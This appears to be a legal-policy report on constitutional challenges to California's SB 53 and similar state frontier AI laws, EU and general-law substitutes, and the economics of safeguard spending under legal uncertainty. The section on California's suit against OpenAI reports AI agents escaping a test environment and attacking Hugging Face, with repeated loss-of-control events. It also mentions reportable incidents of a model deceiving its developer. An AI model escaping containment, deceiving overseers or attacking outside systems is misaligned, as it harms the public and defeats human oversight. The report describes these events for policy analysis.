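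The equal protection claim therefore does not apply to the frontier laws, which do not mention race, sex or any other protected group. The Justice Department could not use Section 902 against them. It would have to file its own suit or ask a judge's permission to join someone else's, and it would need one of the claims below.

### Burden on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not favor their own businesses over those of other states, or burden interstate trade too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this the dormant Commerce Clause.

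The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows, and nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. Producers argued that the ban in effect regulated farms in Iowa and elsewhere. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of their case and rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it has large effects outside the state.

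*Ross* left in place the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law that treats all states' businesses alike still fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Six justices accepted that courts can still apply this test. Five thought the producers had plausibly claimed a substantial burden, but one of those five, Justice Barrett, believed judges could not compare that burden with the moral benefit California's voters wanted. The producers lost by that one vote, so the case gives state laws less protection than its result suggests.

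A developer challenging SB 53 would argue, as some Republicans have, that California is in effect setting a national standard. Each additional state law adds a deadline, a form or an audit.

California has a good reply to the claim that SB 53 unduly burdens interstate commerce. The law treats California companies exactly like others, and it falls heavily on the state's own industry because many of the largest developers are based in San Francisco and Silicon Valley. It requires companies to produce documents, which is a lighter burden than rebuilding barns, as pork producers had to do under Proposition 12, the California law the Supreme Court upheld in 2023. Judges would find protection against catastrophes easier to weigh against that burden than animal welfare. The three states' rules also don't contradict each other.

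This claim has perhaps a 2 percent chance of succeeding against SB 53 or the RAISE Act. It would be more likely to succeed against a state law that ordered developers to retrain models or to withhold them from customers nationwide.

### Three tests for compelled speech

A law that makes a company publish something regulates its speech, and the outcome usually depends on which test the court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out three:

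1. Strict scrutiny is the default for laws that dictate what someone must say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and laws rarely pass.
2. Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. This is often called the *Central Hudson* test.
3. The *Zauderer* test covers commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". They need only be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome, so most survive.

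*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) was about a lawyer whose advertisement promised no legal fees for losing clients but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. Applying a lenient test, the Supreme Court let Ohio require that disclosure. For years, lower courts used the same test for all kinds of business disclosures.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the *Zauderer* test harder to use. California had required clinics that oppose abortion to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because abortion is plainly a controversial topic. Sokhansanj and Arnold show that the Ninth Circuit has since extended "controversial" well beyond politics, blocking cancer warnings for the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. But the court upheld a city's warning about radiation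 from cell phones.

Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 are closer to SB 53. California had required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Milan Smith held that this was probably unconstitutional. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (Goldman, 2024) recounts the court's reasoning that a company's opinion on such subjects does not become commercial speech just because the company has written it into a policy. But the court suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies.

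The other decision, *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), involved a law that made online businesses assess the risks their products posed to children and plan how to reduce them. The same judge applied strict scrutiny because the law required businesses to form and express opinions about harmful content. California pointed out that the reports would stay confidential, but the court answered that the First Amendment can apply even when only the government receives the speech.

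### What the November 2026 climate ruling adds

*Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on November 9, is the most useful precedent for SB 53 because it distinguishes between kinds of corporate disclosure that SB 53 also requires. The case concerned two California laws from 2023. SB 253 requires large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to report their financial risks from climate change. The challengers included the US Chamber of Commerce and the American Farm Bureau Federation, according to *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026).

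| Disclosure in the climate case | How the court treated it | Closest duty in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys | Commercial speech, probably valid | Basic facts about a model; results of tests already run; incident reports |
| Emissions by suppliers, customers and other third parties | Noncommercial speech, probably invalid | No exact match, but some risk assessments predict what users will do with a model |
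| Reports on climate-related financial risk | Noncommercial speech, probably invalid | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments; parts of the framework |

The emissions reports passed because they were factual and concerned the company's own conduct. The court stressed that no company had to "assign moral significance to its emissions" (quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the risk reports failed because they required predictions about an uncertain future and value-laden judgments on a contested subject, within a structure the state prescribed.

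The ruling is preliminary and decides only which claims are likely to succeed. One of the three judges partly dissented, and the full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court could still review it. But unless either court changes the ruling, a trial judge hearing a challenge to SB 53 would have to start from it.

### How the rulings apply to each duty in SB 53

A challenger's best argument against the requirement to publish a framework is that a framework is in substance a risk report. SB 53 makes a developer explain how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Experts differ widely on that prediction, and the White House and California openly disagree about it. A company that considers the whole subject overblown must still write about the ten topics the state chose, using the state's definition of the risk.

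California would reply that SB 53 requires developers to disclose their practices, not their beliefs. Each developer sets its own thresholds and chooses its own protections, and the law does not stop it from adding that it considers the risk remote. On this view, a framework resembles the existing policies that a state can make companies disclose under *X Corp.*, and it also gives customers and investors information about a product they are paying for. Private ownership would not necessarily weaken the investor argument, since the Ninth Circuit refused to fault SB 253 for covering private companies.

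The state's reply is stronger for some of the ten topics than for others. How a company secures its model weights and whether it hires outside evaluators are facts about its operations, but the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous are harder to present as factual. A court could block the requirement to cover thresholds and leave the rest in force. If someone sues, the framework duty as a whole has perhaps an 85 percent chance of surviving.

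Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, the languages it supports and its intended uses. This requirement is similar to product labeling and should easily pass even intermediate scrutiny.

Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and the comparison with SB 261 weakens California's case for this requirement. Many of these assessments estimate whether a malicious user could turn the model into a weapon, so they involve both prediction and third parties. California could argue that SB 53 requires a summary of work the company has already done, whereas SB 261 made companies form a judgment for the state. That distinction is real but weaker than it looks, because a developer can't comply with its framework without doing the assessments. The summary requirement has perhaps a 70 percent chance of surviving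 a suit.

Confidential incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and describe events that have happened, such as a theft of weights that led to an injury. After *NetChoice*, California can't rely on confidentiality alone to defend these reports, but it doesn't need to, because they are factual, concern the company's own models and serve an obvious need for emergency planning. States already require companies to report data breaches and workplace deaths. A challenger's best target would be the fourth kind of incident, a model's deception of its developer, because someone must judge whether the deception shows "materially" higher risk. A court could strike down the requirement to report that kind and keep the other three.

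SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send the same office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are also confidential, but their content is much closer to that of the reports in *NetChoice*, where the reporting requirement failed. This requirement's chance of surviving a challenge is therefore closer to that of the requirement to publish summaries.

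New York's RAISE Act imposes almost the same duties, but a challenge to it would go before the Second Circuit, which isn't bound by Ninth Circuit rulings. In 2009, the Second Circuit applied the lenient test when it upheld New York City's requirement that restaurants post calorie counts on menus. The RAISE Act's odds therefore look slightly better, even though the detail it requires gives a challenger more to object to. Illinois is in a third circuit, and its law has a distinctive problem because it requires a developer to publish an auditor's report on itself. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are warier of disclosures that undercut a company's own message. However, investors have long relied on published audits of company accounts, which should help the state.

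### What would happen under strict scrutiny

If a court applied strict scrutiny to SB 53, California would have a stronger interest than it had in the climate case, since preventing mass deaths is surely compelling. The state would have more trouble showing that it had no less restrictive option. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit suggested that California could instead encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly.

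California can answer the argument that voluntary disclosure is enough by pointing to the Legislature's finding that developers' voluntary frameworks were inconsistent and sometimes inadequate. The argument that the state could have regulated conduct directly is harder to answer, because it considered a law of that kind, SB 1047, and the governor vetoed it. Legislators then chose transparency partly because it was less of a burden on developers. Under the First Amendment, however, a light duty to publish can be easier to challenge than a heavier duty to act, such as a requirement to keep model weights at a certain level of security, which would compel no speech.

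Evidence will matter even under the intermediate test. In the climate case, the court credited studies finding that mandatory reporting had cut companies' own emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. California has no comparable evidence for SB 53, and its first summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027, so if a challenge were filed soon, the state would have a plausible theory but little data to support it.

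### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a high-level summary of the data they used to train a model, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the law as modest but says the complaint is worth following as a preview of future constitutional arguments.

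Judge Jesus Bernal refused in early March to block the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he found xAI had the right to sue because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But he also found that the company had described its alleged trade secrets too abstractly. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals".

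The ruling gave California only a limited win on speech. Bernal held that the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help the public compare models on the market. He leaned toward seeing the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but declined to use the lenient *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has rarely applied it outside misleading advertising. Under the intermediate test, he thought it was too early to say whether the law demanded more than necessary, and he warned of "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

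The case is now before the Ninth Circuit. xAI filed its opening brief on May 15, and California's answer was due on July 15, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). The state argued that the law serves "an important governmental interest", according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Supporters who filed on July 22 included a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups (Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, *Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2026) and the Knight Institute (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). No decision had appeared by early December, and AB 2013 remained in force.

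The decision's effect on SB 53 depends on its grounds. A ruling on vagueness or trade secrets would threaten SB 53 very little, since it defines catastrophic risk by casualty counts and dollar amounts and lets developers redact trade secrets, but a ruling that strict scrutiny applies to any disclosure by an AI developer would threaten nearly all of SB 53. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the law, told Transformer that the chance of an xAI win was "probably pretty low".

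The climate ruling makes a broad win for xAI less likely. The data a company trains on is a fact about its own operations, much like its emissions, and the panel that hears xAI's appeal will normally have to follow *Sanchez*. A win for California on that ground would protect the factual parts of SB 53, but it could make the law's risk summaries look worse if the court praised AB 2013 for sticking to facts.

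### National security and foreign affairs

Courts can also strike down state laws that interfere with the federal government's conduct of foreign policy. The most relevant case, *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), involved a California disclosure law. The state required insurers to publish details of policies they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors make claims. President Clinton had meanwhile reached agreements with Germany, Austria and France to settle such claims through a voluntary process. The Supreme Court struck down the law, 5 to 4, because it interfered with that diplomacy.

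A challenger would say that frontier AI is now also a matter of national security. The White House has taken that position, and in June the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict a model. The challenger would argue that if fifty states can demand reports on how companies protect model weights, foreign spies will have fifty more places to look for that information, and American negotiators will have less control over what rivals learn.

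*Garamendi* rested on agreements with foreign governments, and no such agreement covers AI developers' safety frameworks. A presidential policy against state regulation is a much weaker basis for preemption, particularly since the Court ruled against President Bush in *Medellín*. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology. SB 53 doesn't permit or forbid any transfer, and it allows companies to redact material for national security, so a developer can normally obey both it and the export controls.

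It is easier to imagine a narrower conflict, in which a federal agency classifies results from testing a model's ability to design weapons and SB 53 seems to require the developer to summarize them. The federal secrecy rule would override SB 53, but only for those results. There is about a 1 percent chance that a challenge based on foreign affairs or national security defeats the main duties of any of the three laws by the end of 2028. That chance would rise if the United States and China signed an agreement on what AI developers may disclose.

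### What a partial loss would leave in force

A court that finds one provision unconstitutional has to decide whether the rest of the law can stand. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit sent that question back to the trial judge, so the entire law could still be blocked because of the part about third parties, even though companies had just reported their own emissions. It had done the same in *X Corp.*, where the parties had barely argued the point, according to Law Commentary's *California Law Making Social Media Companies Report "Terms of Service" Enjoined*. California later settled that case and dropped the contested reporting requirement, but social media companies still have to post their terms of service.

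SB 53's severability clause makes a similar result likely. California courts also ask whether the remaining provisions work on their own and whether the legislature would have wanted them. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection pass both tests easily because neither depends on a published framework.

The estimates below assume an even chance that someone sues over SB 53 in time for a ruling by the end of 2028. xAI is the most likely plaintiff, given its two earlier suits, and it has better arguments because of the climate ruling than it had when SB 53 took effect. The estimates are rough and cover all constitutional claims together.

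| Duty | Chance a court blocks it if someone sues | Overall chance by the end of 2028 | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | 15% | About 8% | Basic model facts, incident reports and whistleblower protection |
| Summaries of risk assessments | 30% | 15% | The framework and everything else |
| Basic facts about models | 5% | 2–3% | Nearly all of the law |
| Incident reports | 5% | 2–3% | The framework, model reports and whistleblower protection |

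Losing the summaries would make it harder for outsiders to check whether a developer had followed its framework, but the developer would still have to follow it. Losing the framework would be far worse, because developers would have nothing to follow and Illinois's yearly audit would lose most of its purpose. New York's act has no whistleblower protection, so it would be left with incident reports and basic facts about models.

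An injunction against California's attorney general would not bind New York's, so a court could block one state's law while the other two stayed in force. But the three laws share so much wording that a Supreme Court ruling against SB 53's framework duty would probably end the same duty in all three states.

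## What would still bind developers if the state laws fell

Developers that sell in Europe would still have to do most of the safety work that SB 53 makes them describe, because the EU AI Act requires it. General state law would still punish false safety claims and serious harm, and federal officials could still block a model they thought dangerous. The clearest losses would be protection for employees who report dangers when no law has been broken, and the duty to tell a US authority about safety incidents.

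Losing a state law changes a developer's incentives only if nothing else requires the same thing. If Congress replaced the state duties with federal ones, as the main 2026 bills would, developers might lose few obligations. They could lose more if a court struck down the state laws. A First Amendment ruling against SB 53's disclosures would also threaten a federal law that required the same disclosures, leaving developers bound mainly by foreign law and by laws that regulate conduct.

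### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, including American ones. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Their developers have four extra duties:

1. Evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests that try to make it misbehave.
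2. Assess and mitigate systemic risks.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.
4. Maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

These are duties to act, whereas SB 53 only holds a developer to its own framework.

In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how to comply with the EU AI Act. Under its safety chapter, a developer writes a safety and security framework, sends the AI Office a report on each model, and reports serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

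*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of frontier AI rules, including SB 53 and the EU code. It finds that all nine share four core elements: a safety framework, risk assessment, mitigation and publication. It also concludes that the EU covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any US state law.

The match is weakest on publication. Signatories give their full framework to the AI Office but have to publish only a summary, and only where that helps assess or reduce systemic risk. SB 53 requires developers to publish the framework itself, with redactions. The EU rules apply to models on the European market, so, unlike SB 53, they may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

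The EU duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to fine model developers followed a year later. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

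In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, by up to 16 months. EU lawmakers took up the proposal in 2026. It did not change the duties for general-purpose models or their August 2026 enforcement date. But the EU could postpone those duties too, and the Trump administration has objected to European regulation of American technology companies.

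There is perhaps a 75 percent chance that the EU will still have a framework duty at least as demanding as SB 53's at the end of 2028, and about an 8 percent chance that a court will block SB 53's duty by then. If the two risks are independent, there is only about a 2 percent chance that a court will free a developer that sells in Europe from SB 53's duty and that no equally demanding EU duty will apply.

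The EU rules are a stronger backstop for model-weight security than for misuse filters. A developer could keep the filters on for European customers and switch them off for Americans, though the bad publicity would discourage most from doing so. But it has to secure model weights everywhere it stores them, because a copy stolen in Texas works as well as one stolen in Ireland.

### The laws behind California's suit against OpenAI

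In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16.

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, both decades older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a prosecutor can use it to penalize a breach of another statute. In principle that statute could be SB 53, but SB 53 doesn't appear in the complaint's opening allegations, and the state's theory doesn't depend on it.

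OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. The state says this was misleading because OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape and did not follow its own internal policies. The state also argues that the testing was a public nuisance because it endangered anyone with a computer on the internet. According to the state, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

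SB 53 did not cover the attack itself, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured.

The older laws may also cost a developer more than SB 53 would. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so it takes 400 violations to equal one maximum fine under SB 53. But a court can count every misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

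The outcome of the nuisance claim is harder to predict. California courts accepted one against makers of lead paint, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected one against an opioid maker in 2021. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's defense that the suit singles it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab." That defense might help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it does not help with the deception claim, since a company that knew of the problem had less excuse for reassuring the public.

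A second recent California law, AB 316, will also make it hard for OpenAI to blame the agents. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Because AB 316 applies only to AI, a broad preemption clause might remove it while leaving the two older laws in place.

### What general law can and can't replace

States without a frontier safety law have used their general laws in the same way. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI over ChatGPT under the state's consumer protection statute and common law. The suit has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, product liability and public nuisance (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*).

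After the Hugging Face attack, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's told OpenAI to preserve its records (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office blamed inadequate safeguards (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama then subpoenaed the company to find out whether its safety controls had broken consumer protection law (MLex, *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

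The attorneys general of Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania and Alabama are all Republicans. Their party has led the push for preemption, so their use of generally applicable laws makes Congress more likely to leave those laws alone. Most preemption proposals since 2025 have exempted such laws.

The exemption is important because a broad preemption clause can reach general laws too. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), frequent flyers sued the airline for devaluing their miles. The Supreme Court held that the Airline Deregulation Act blocked their claim under Illinois's consumer fraud law but let them sue for breach of contract. Even with an exemption, an AI developer could argue that a court order specifying how it must test models is, in effect, a regulation of AI development.

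General law also falls short as a substitute for SB 53 because it mostly applies after something has gone wrong and doesn't tell a developer in advance how much protection is enough. A company designing a data center in 2027 would have to guess what a judge or jury in 2031 would consider reasonable.

It is also a slow way to get information. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accused OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and withholding details of other incidents. A reporting duty would avoid much of that dispute, but only if it defined incidents broadly enough, which SB 53 did not.

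### Federal action without a safety statute

The federal government has already shown it can stop a frontier model without a safety law. Its June 12, 2026, order on Anthropic's Fable 5 model used export controls, which can treat access by a foreign national as an export even inside the United States. CSIS reports that the order also covered Mythos, a related model whose ability to find software flaws had alarmed officials in April. A public service can't easily check every user's citizenship, which helps explain why the order amounted to a recall.

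Bullock takes no position on whether the restriction was wise, since that depends on how serious the vulnerability behind it was. He objects to the method, because officials seemed to have been caught by surprise, used powers that Congress had not designed for frontier AI, and gave Anthropic no due process.

A developer also could hardly have predicted the export restriction from federal policy. After Mythos appeared, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was considering an order requiring future models to be "proven safe" before release. The order that came out in June only set up a voluntary program for giving the government early access. The export restriction followed the same month.

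The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, also has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. These tests could uncover dangers that a company has missed. But the agreements are voluntary, so a developer can leave when the conditions become inconvenient, and they do not replace SB 53's requirement to publish a framework and follow it.

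The threat of federal action gives a developer a reason to invest in safeguards only if they make that action less likely. Suppose a forced withdrawal would cost a company $1 billion. If a clear rule meant that a better cyber-misuse filter would cut the yearly risk of withdrawal from 5 percent to 1 percent, the filter would save an expected $40 million a year. If officials acted less predictably and the filter cut the risk only to 4 percent, it would save an expected $10 million a year.

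Even the lower figure is ten times SB 53's maximum fine for a violation. Discretionary action may therefore push developers harder than the state law does on the dangers that currently worry officials, such as hacking. But it is a poor basis for a five-year program, because the officials and their worries may change before it ends.

### Customers, insurers and public promises

There is little evidence that customers demand protection against catastrophic risk. Large business customers commonly ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 security audit, which covers how the supplier protects their data. Some of these controls also help protect model weights. But the audit doesn't test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and a bank buying a coding assistant has no special reason to ask about that.

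The federal government is a more demanding customer. CSIS argues that because most leading developers work with the government, all of them need sound cyber and physical security. This pressure again favors data center security.

Insurers have so far moved away from covering AI risk. In late 2025 several US insurers, including W. R. Berkley, asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from business policies. An insurer that doesn't cover a loss has no reason to inspect the safeguards against it. If insurers began to sell large policies for AI accidents, this could change, because they would want to check a developer's tests and security before setting a price.

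Some promises bind a developer by contract. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with California that included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. *Wolens* suggests that such an agreement could survive preemption better than a state statute because the company itself accepted the terms. OpenAI might reply that it accepted them only because the state had power over the restructuring. The agreement also does not bind other developers.

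Purely voluntary promises are weaker. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, twenty AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. If SB 53 fell, consumer protection law would still punish a company that claimed to follow its framework and didn't. But that law would not stop the company from announcing a weaker framework, or from withdrawing its framework and saying nothing.

SB 53 also gives outsiders a legal basis for complaint when a developer breaks a promise. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law with a new model, and OpenAI denied it (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Without SB 53, the group would have had to show that OpenAI misled someone.

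### Whistleblowers and incident reports

California's general whistleblower law already protects employees who report illegal conduct. SB 53 adds protection for employees who report a serious danger to the public even if no law has been broken. Bullock considers this kind of protection crucial because legal AI development could still create serious risks.

If SB 53 fell, a limited number of employees would lose whistleblower protection, because late amendments narrowed eligibility, as Winshell explains in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). But the employees who qualify work on the risks the law covers, so they are the most likely to notice a danger first. The EU code also includes whistleblower protection, but a worker fired in San Francisco would struggle to enforce a commitment the company made to the EU.

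The general law would also protect employees less if the framework duty fell. Currently, an employee who reports that a company has abandoned its published framework is reporting a violation of SB 53. Without that duty, the employee would be protected only if they believed the company had broken some other law, such as the ban on deceptive practices.

The nearest substitute for the state laws' incident reporting requirements is a federal securities rule. It requires companies with publicly traded shares, but not private companies, to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. A theft of valuable model weights would probably qualify even if nobody had been hurt, so on this point the rule is stricter than SB 53. The rule probably would not cover a model that deceived its developer without affecting the company's finances.

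OpenAI announced a voluntary incident-reporting framework on September 16, according to AiSeek's news summary *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents, Citing at Least 80 Loss-of-Control Events* (2026). It had also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI took both steps after the Hugging Face attack, while state officials were pressing it for answers, so they are weak evidence of what it would report without such an attack or pressure.

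The table covers the case where no part of SB 53 remains in force, no federal safety law has replaced it, and the developer sells its models in the EU.

| Duty in SB 53 | EU rules | General US law | Voluntary or private pressure | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework | Full version to the AI Office; sometimes a public summary | No duty | Seoul commitments | Most of the work, less of the publicity |
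| Follow the framework | Yes, plus a duty to mitigate risk | Only where a breach misleads the public or causes harm | OpenAI's agreement with California | Most of it |
| Publish risk summaries for new models | Report to the AI Office | No duty | Companies' own reports | Most of the work, less of the publicity |
| Send the state risk summaries for internal models | Doubtful | No duty | Voluntary federal testing | **None** |
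| Report critical safety incidents to a US authority | Reports go to the EU | Securities disclosure by listed companies, for some incidents | OpenAI's reporting framework | **None for most incidents** |
| Public US summary of incidents, which the state compiles | No | No | No | **None** |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Limited | State consumer protection law and the FTC Act | Reputation | Nearly all of it |
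| Protect employees who report illegal conduct | Yes, but hard to use from the US | California's general whistleblower law | Company policies | Most of it |
| Protect employees who report lawful but serious dangers | Same | No clear protection | Company policies | **None in US law** |

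## How to calculate the effect of doubt on safeguard spending

Doubt about a law can stop a developer from paying for an expensive safeguard, even if the law will probably survive any given year. But doubt can only reduce the financial incentive the law provided. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 seem to add little to the financial case for most safeguards, so doubt about them probably changes few decisions. Preemption would do more damage by removing the prospect of stricter state laws.

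### A safeguard that costs 60

Suppose a safeguard costs $60 million now and lasts five years. Each year it saves the developer $20 million in legal exposure, meaning the fines, legal fees and settlements the developer would otherwise expect to pay.

Money saved later is worth less than money saved now. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the first year's saving of 20 is worth 18.2 today and the fifth year's is worth 12.4. All five together are worth 75.8, which is more than the safeguard costs.

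If the law has only an 80 percent chance of surviving each year, the chance that it is still in force drops to 64 percent after two years and 33 percent after five. The expected savings are then 42.5, and the developer would lose 17.5 on average by building the safeguard.

That assumes nothing replaces the law if it falls. If there is a 70 percent chance that an equally demanding and lasting duty replaces it immediately, the savings are worth 65.8, which again exceeds the safeguard's cost. If the new duty is as fragile as the old one and has the same chance of being replaced, the savings are worth 64.0, still more than the cost.

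| Case | Value of savings | Gain or loss after paying 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The law is certain to last | 75.8 | +15.8 |
| 80% yearly survival, no replacement | 42.5 | −17.5 |
| 80% yearly survival, 70% chance of an equally fragile replacement | 64.0 | +4.0 |
| 80% yearly survival, 70% chance of a lasting replacement | 65.8 | +5.8 |

The general formula, for a lasting replacement, is:

V = sum over t = 1 to T of B × [q + (1 − q) × sᵗ] ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

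- V is the present value of the savings. The developer should build if V exceeds the cost, C.
- B is the legal exposure that the safeguard saves each year (here 20).
- T is the number of years that the safeguard lasts (5).
- s is the law's yearly survival probability (0.8).
- q is the replacement probability (0.7, or 0 if nothing replaces the law).
- r is the discount rate (0.1).

The part in square brackets is the chance that either the law or its replacement is in force in year t.

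If nothing replaces a preempted state law, the law needs about a 92 percent chance of surviving each year for the developer to break even. If that chance is 80 percent, the probability of a replacement must be about 53 percent. A planner who is unsure what Congress will do may therefore learn more by asking what a preemption bill would put in place of state law than by refining an estimate of whether it will pass.

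The example deliberately uses a high yearly risk of 20 percent. The most likely threat, a federal statute, has about a 20 percent chance of displacing the state laws over two years, and it would nearly always impose federal duties of its own. A court ruling is less likely but would leave a bigger gap, so q should be lower for a ruling.

The replacement could also be stricter than the law it displaced. If avoiding a breach of the new duty saved the developer 40 a year instead of 20, the expected savings in the last row of the table would rise to 89.1, more than the developer would save under a state law that was certain to last. With a 70 percent probability of replacement, doubt about the state law no longer discourages safeguard spending once the replacement is about 1.4 times as strict.

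### Doubt as a tax on investment

*Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries* (Rodrik, 1989) works out a simpler version of this calculation for countries where governments often announced reforms that businesses did not expect to last. It shows that doubt works like a yearly tax on investment, equal to the yearly risk of reversal multiplied by the costs an investor can't recover, including the cost of getting out. If those costs are three-quarters of the price of the capital, a government would need a subsidy of 7.5 percentage points to offset a 10 percent risk of reversal. This holds even for investors who don't mind risk.

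Rodrik's rule gives a tax on the safeguard of 20 percent of its upfront cost of 60, or 12 a year. The five-year calculation gives almost the same answer. If the law is certain to survive, the safeguard has to save 15.8 a year to break even. If the law has an 80 percent chance of surviving each year and nothing would replace it, the safeguard has to save 28.2 a year, or 12.4 more.

Rodrik also warns that doubt can be self-fulfilling. Companies that have invested in response to a reform lobby to keep it, so a reform that nobody believes in attracts no investment and has no defenders. The same could happen with frontier safety laws. A developer that has paid for a safeguard would want its rivals held to the same standard, while one that has held off would save money if the law no longer applied. This effect is probably modest for the three state laws, because complying with them costs large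 developers little and judges shouldn't care who has invested. It would matter more for a law that required expensive protections.

### The value of waiting a year

A developer can also postpone the decision. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* compares a company's chance to invest to a financial option, which loses its value once the company uses it. A company that spends money it can't get back gives up the chance to learn more first, and should count that loss as part of the cost.

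*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) illustrates this with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. Building now has an expected gain of $300, so the usual rule is to build. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected gain of $386.

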